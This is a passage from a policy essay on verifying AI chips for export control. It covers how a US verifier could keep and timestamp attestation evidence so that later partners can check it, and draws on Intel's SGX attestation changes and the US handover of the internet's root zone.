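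| Verifier's key fixed in the hardware | New chips | They may never answer a second verifier |
| Evidence encrypted to one key | New firmware, or new chips if the key is in the hardware | Only the key's owner can read their evidence |
| Records that keep only pass or fail | Nothing restores the missing evidence | Nobody can recheck their history |

The changes that need coordination are slow even when nobody objects. In late 2022 Intel announced that it would retire two old versions of the interface through which customers fetch certificates for its processors. It set a deadline of October 31, 2025, according to *End of Life Reminder (Oct 31, 2025)*, a notice on Intel's support forum. It later moved the deadline to April 30, 2026, according to another notice, *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*. Intel allowed about three and a half years for a technical change that involved no dispute between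 governments.

Birkholz and colleagues make devices responsible for sending evidence only to verifiers they trust. A chip designer could enforce this by burning the approved verifier's key into the chip, so that it answered no other verifier. This would make the owner safer from snooping, but it could be a mistake because no later partner could ever query the chip. Keeping the list of approved verifiers in firmware would avoid this problem, although whoever signs the firmware could then add a verifier without telling the owner.

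Nvidia's current chips don't have this problem, since customers can already check the evidence with a local verifier. A government might still want to encrypt the evidence to its own key, so that smugglers couldn't see what their chips were reporting. If that key were built into the hardware and the government later wanted to share verification, replacing 500,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $15 billion.

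Missing records are worse in one respect, because even new chips can't replace them. They are also much cheaper to avoid.

### What could a partner who joins in year five check?

Suppose the United States sets up a verifier that checks 100,000 chips once a day, including some in American data centers, and China joins in year five. By then the verifier has made 146 million checks. Chinese officials want to know whether 3,000 chips in Nevada ran approved firmware throughout the second half of year three.

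If the server kept only verdicts, the officials would receive about 540,000 entries that read "pass". They could confirm only that the American server had signed them. A fresh check would show what the chips were running in year five.

If the server had also kept the signed evidence, the officials could recheck every signature and measurement, as long as someone had saved the reference values and revocation notices from year three. But they still couldn't be sure when the chips had signed it. If the chips still accepted the old firmware in year five, the American operator could have reloaded it then, had each chip sign 180 new replies, and written a false log of nonces to match, all in a short time.

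The operator therefore has to decide how to date the evidence before the first check. Birkholz and colleagues say that the choice of a method for proving freshness "must be made very early in the design", because it affects how many messages the parties exchange and whether their systems work together. They were writing about live checks, which an operator can repeat if something goes wrong. The advice is even more important for an archive, because nobody can repeat a check from year three.

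One method they describe is to have the device sign the time along with its measurements. But many protected processors have no trustworthy clock and would have to get the time from the host computer, which the data center controls.

The operator could instead date the evidence with two standard tools, and would not need a partner to do it:

1. Each day, it takes a number *b* from a public random number generator and combines it with a secret number *r* of its own: *nonce* = *H*(*b* ‖ *r*). Nobody can work out the nonce before *b* is public, so the chip must have signed its reply after that.
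2. At the end of the day, it hashes all the evidence and the log of nonces into a single root, as in an append-only log, and publishes the root. The evidence must have existed by then.

A partner who joined later could check both to confirm that each reply came from the day the operator claimed. The partner would have to trust the public generator, so the operator could combine numbers from several generators, including one outside the United States. After joining, the partner could add its own number, as in a joint nonce.

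Keeping the evidence would take little storage. Even at 10 kilobytes per reply, four years of replies would come to about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

The archive would still not reveal chips that the operator never challenged. It also would not prove where chips had been, because nobody could recheck the landmark servers' readings.

Current plans may not preserve the evidence. Nvidia's verification service returns only a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia did not say in its launch announcement whether the service keeps the evidence behind that result. The Chip Security Act might leave BIS with even less evidence. An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) would let the Commerce Department require reports whenever a chip's security mechanism failed to confirm what it should. BIS would then have records of failures but no evidence about the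 chips that passed.

A new agreement could work without the history if it covered only conduct from year five onwards, but the parties would probably want to account for older chips. If Nvidia had sold 120,000 chips and only 110,000 responded to the first joint check, the archive would show when each of the other 10,000 had last responded.

### How did Intel let others check its processors?

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in an enclave and attest to a remote user what is running there. When Intel launched SGX, nobody else could check the evidence. Chen, Zhang and Lai (2019), in *OPERA*, describe the original process:

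1. The processor signed its evidence with a key from a group that could include millions of machines. The signature showed that the processor was genuine but not which machine it was in.
2. Intel's software on the machine encrypted the evidence with Intel's public key.
3. The customer forwarded the encrypted evidence to Intel.
4. Intel decrypted and checked it, and returned a signed verdict.

*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) explains that Intel designed early versions of SGX with privacy in mind, because they were for personal machines whose owners might not want to be identified. Intel ran a checking service instead of publishing the public keys for its groups of processors. The service's signed reply included the original evidence, so a third party could confirm Intel's conclusion about that evidence but could not repeat the check.

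The design protected the machine's owner better than it protected the customer. Intel could see which customer was checking which program, and every check depended on Intel's service.

In December 2018 Intel introduced a second method that let others run their own verifiers. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) says large companies and service providers had consistently asked for this. Intel's guide to the new method says some of their networks couldn't reach the internet, and some customers didn't want to leave decisions about trust to an outsider.

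Processors using the new method sign evidence with an ordinary digital signature, and Intel issues a certificate for each machine. Chen and Zhang (2020) point out in *MAGE* that anyone with the certificate can check the signature.

#### What changed in the hardware

The new method needed a processor feature called Flexible Launch Control, which lets the machine's owner control which enclaves can start. Previously, Intel controlled this, including for any enclave with access to the machine's unique identifier, which a verifier needs to find the right certificate.

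To use SGX, a customer needed a processor that supported it and a computer whose manufacturer had enabled it in the BIOS, the machine's startup software. In *SGX models that support DCAP*, a discussion on Intel's support forum, an Intel employee said that only the top three models in one early server family supported the feature. One customer bought a Hewlett Packard Enterprise server with a suitable processor but found no BIOS setting to turn SGX on.

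#### What happened to the older chips

Intel ran both methods for more than six years. According to Intel's support pages, two families of server processors could use either method, while the larger server processors that followed supported only the new one. Intel says data center customers had moved to the new method because it gave them more control and made them less reliant on Intel.

Intel closed the original service on April 2, 2025, and recommended two replacements, its Trust Authority service and the new method. But the Trust Authority doesn't accept the old kind of evidence, and Intel (2024) says a processor can produce the new kind only if it has Flexible Launch Control and the feature is unlocked. Older chips without Flexible Launch Control therefore seem to have lost every form of remote attestation Intel supports, though Intel doesn't say so outright. Many of the products involved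 had already passed the end of their servicing lives.

Chen and colleagues had built a software workaround for the older chips. Intel's service verified one enclave on each machine, perhaps once a day. That enclave then attested to the other enclaves on the machine with evidence that anyone could check. Intel no longer saw each check, but the first enclave still had to renew its approval through Intel, so the original version could not have continued once Intel closed the service.

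The case supports the claim of lock-in, though some of the lock-in was Intel's choice. Intel could fully open the system only on processors with a new feature, and it eventually stopped supporting the others. But the key that encrypted the evidence was in Intel's software, so Intel could presumably have removed the encryption with an update and published the group keys. It had little commercial reason to do that for products it was already replacing.

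Customers can judge the evidence themselves, but they still rely on Intel to vouch for the chips, because Intel signs the certificates, the revocation lists and the reference data. Chen and colleagues warn that if a data center's operator runs the verifier and is the only one with access to the certificates, the operator could approve a program running on a machine with no SGX protection.

The conversion also gave users somewhat less privacy, because the new certificates identify individual machines. That would not be a drawback for AI chips, since any verifier would have to know which chip it was checking.

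### How did the United States hand over the internet's root?

The US government gave up its oversight of the internet's root functions on October 1, 2016. The most important is managing the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .uk and the servers that handle them. Computers around the world depend on this list to find websites.

From 1998 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, managed the system under agreements with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. When ICANN wanted to change the root zone file, NTIA confirmed that ICANN had followed its procedures and authorized the company Verisign to make the change. NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) calls this role "largely clerical" and says the government had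 always meant it to be temporary. NTIA never refused a request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*.

The handover still took more than two years to arrange:

1. In March 2014 NTIA asked ICANN to organize a plan with companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments. It said that it would not accept a government-led or intergovernmental replacement.
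2. Separate groups wrote proposals for domain names, internet addresses and technical standards. The domain-names group missed its first deadline in January 2015, having to decide whether ICANN should oversee itself.
3. The final plan created a separate legal entity to do the technical work under contract to ICANN, with a committee of customers to monitor it. ICANN's community also gained powers to challenge the board and enforce decisions in court.
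4. ICANN and Verisign ran a second system without NTIA alongside the real one for 90 days.
5. NTIA let its contract with ICANN expire.

NTIA had already extended the contract once and could have extended it again until September 2019, so it did not have to hand over before the new arrangements were ready. The only technical change was to remove NTIA's approval step. The successor had already been doing the work for 18 years.

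The transition was harder politically than technically. Members of Congress worried that hostile governments would gain influence over the internet, and tried to delay or prevent the transition, partly by barring NTIA from spending money on it. NTIA replied that its role irritated foreign governments, and that they would push harder for United Nations control if the United States kept that role.

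The case suggests that a temporary contract and a trial run are useful, but it is weak evidence on whether rivals could share a verifier. The root zone file is public, so anyone can spot a wrongful change, whereas an archive of chip records would be full of secrets. ICANN also stayed in California, under American law, and NTIA ruled out the kind of successor that an agreement between the United States and China would probably need. Finally, NTIA gave up a power it had never used to refuse anything, while BIS might be using its verifier every day to find smugglers.

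### What steps could come between one operator and several?

A government could share a verifier in stages and stop at any of them. No published proposal sets out these stages for chips, but each stage uses an existing method.

#### Mirrored logs

With a mirrored log, the national verifier sends each day's root hash to outside parties, who store it. The hash can hide the log's contents, as in a sealed declaration, so BIS could do this from the first day without an agreement with anyone.

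Harack suggests a similar sequence for AI computations, in which the hardware would commit to the data while the work was running and the parties would check it later.

#### Observer nodes

An observer node receives real evidence and judges it, but has no vote on the outcome. Host countries would be sensible first observers. For example, a Malaysian node could be limited to evidence from chips in Malaysia. If BIS said that 500 of those chips had failed attestation, Malaysian officials could recheck the measurements before the owner lost a license.

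An official might also warn a smuggler that BIS had noticed something, so BIS could send the copies a month late. The delay would make the node less useful for urgent disputes, but officials could still audit BIS's work.

Local laws might encourage this arrangement. The amendment filed with the House Rules Committee would require the Commerce Department to clarify how its rules apply in countries with data privacy or data localization laws, which can require companies to keep data within the country. It would also allow new approaches where those laws require them, and a node inside the country might be one.

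#### Dual reporting

Under dual reporting, each data center sends the same evidence to two verifiers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent is software on the host computer, so adding the second verifier's address should not require new chips. The second verifier would need to contribute to the nonce, or it would have to rely on the first verifier to confirm that the evidence is fresh.

The two verifiers could begin with a 90-day trial like ICANN's, in which only the first verifier's results counted. If they checked 100,000 chips a day and software faults caused one false disagreement in every 10,000 checks, officials would have to explain 10 disagreements a day, or 900 over the whole trial. It would be much better to find those faults during a trial than after an agreement had attached penalties to them.

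#### A neutral operator

A neutral operator would take over the server, and several governments would oversee it. This would be easier if the server were already run outside the government. CSET's proposed third party, for example, could change its charter and accept new overseers without moving its engineers out of BIS. But China might reject any organization that BIS had once certified. The original contract should therefore require the operator to give its software and archive to a successor.

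The partners could also join in order of trust, starting with close allies, then the countries that host exported chips, and finally rivals. Each group would uncover problems before the next one joined. But the last group might find the rules already settled and refuse to join a system its rivals had designed.

### Is it better to build centrally first?

Speed is the strongest reason to build a national verifier first. If BIS waited for an agreement with China before checking chips, large-scale smuggling could continue for years. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according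 to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

The United States and China also have no agreement on AI chips that a shared verifier could check, and engineers who guessed at China's requirements might spend years on hardware that China then rejected. A national system would give both sides better information to negotiate with. For instance, during CSET's proposed trial period, BIS could measure how often chips fail a location check even though they are where their owners say they are. Nobody yet knows that rate at scale.

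Secrecy would also make a national verifier hard to share. BIS can't share its leads while it is using them to catch smugglers, at least not with the country receiving the chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also generally requires the Commerce Department to withhold licensing and investigation records from the public unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest, so giving them to a rival would need clear legal authority.

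One argument for keeping options open is that every year BIS runs a closed system, Nvidia sells more chips that may be hard to convert, and more evidence may disappear. BIS would also become more attached to the system. Congress resisted giving up a clerical role over the internet, and would probably fight much harder to keep a map of the world's AI chips.

A closed system could also make other countries less willing to join later. A commentary on the website of China's Fudan University warns that if tracking became a condition for a license exception, US regulators could in principle trace the location and status of chips at research institutions in Europe and Asia. A Chinese university's commentary on this is unlikely to be neutral, but officials elsewhere may have the same worry.

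Converting an export-control system would also give China no evidence about American data centers, the sites it would most want to check. The Chip Security Act covers exported chips, and Nvidia's new requirement covers companies outside the United States. The owners of American data centers have not agreed to foreign checks, and Congress would probably have to pass a new law to impose them.

Harack and colleagues argue that near-term research and policy can make later agreements cheaper and reduce security concerns. That is a reason to prepare early, but a government can do so without sharing anything before it has a partner.

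It seems better to build a national verifier now and avoid the few irreversible choices. The operator should keep the signed evidence, date it with public random numbers and publish a daily hash. The manufacturer should keep any list of approved verifiers out of the permanent hardware. None of this would slow BIS down much or reveal a lead to a smuggler. More expensive preparations, such as new processors designed for two rival governments, can wait until a partner is willing to say what it would accept.

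These precautions add a security risk, because an archive of signed evidence would be a more tempting target than a list of verdicts. BIS could encrypt the archive and divide the key among several American agencies, then give shares of the key to other governments if it decided to give them access. It would also have to protect the archive for years without knowing whether any partner would ever ask to see it.
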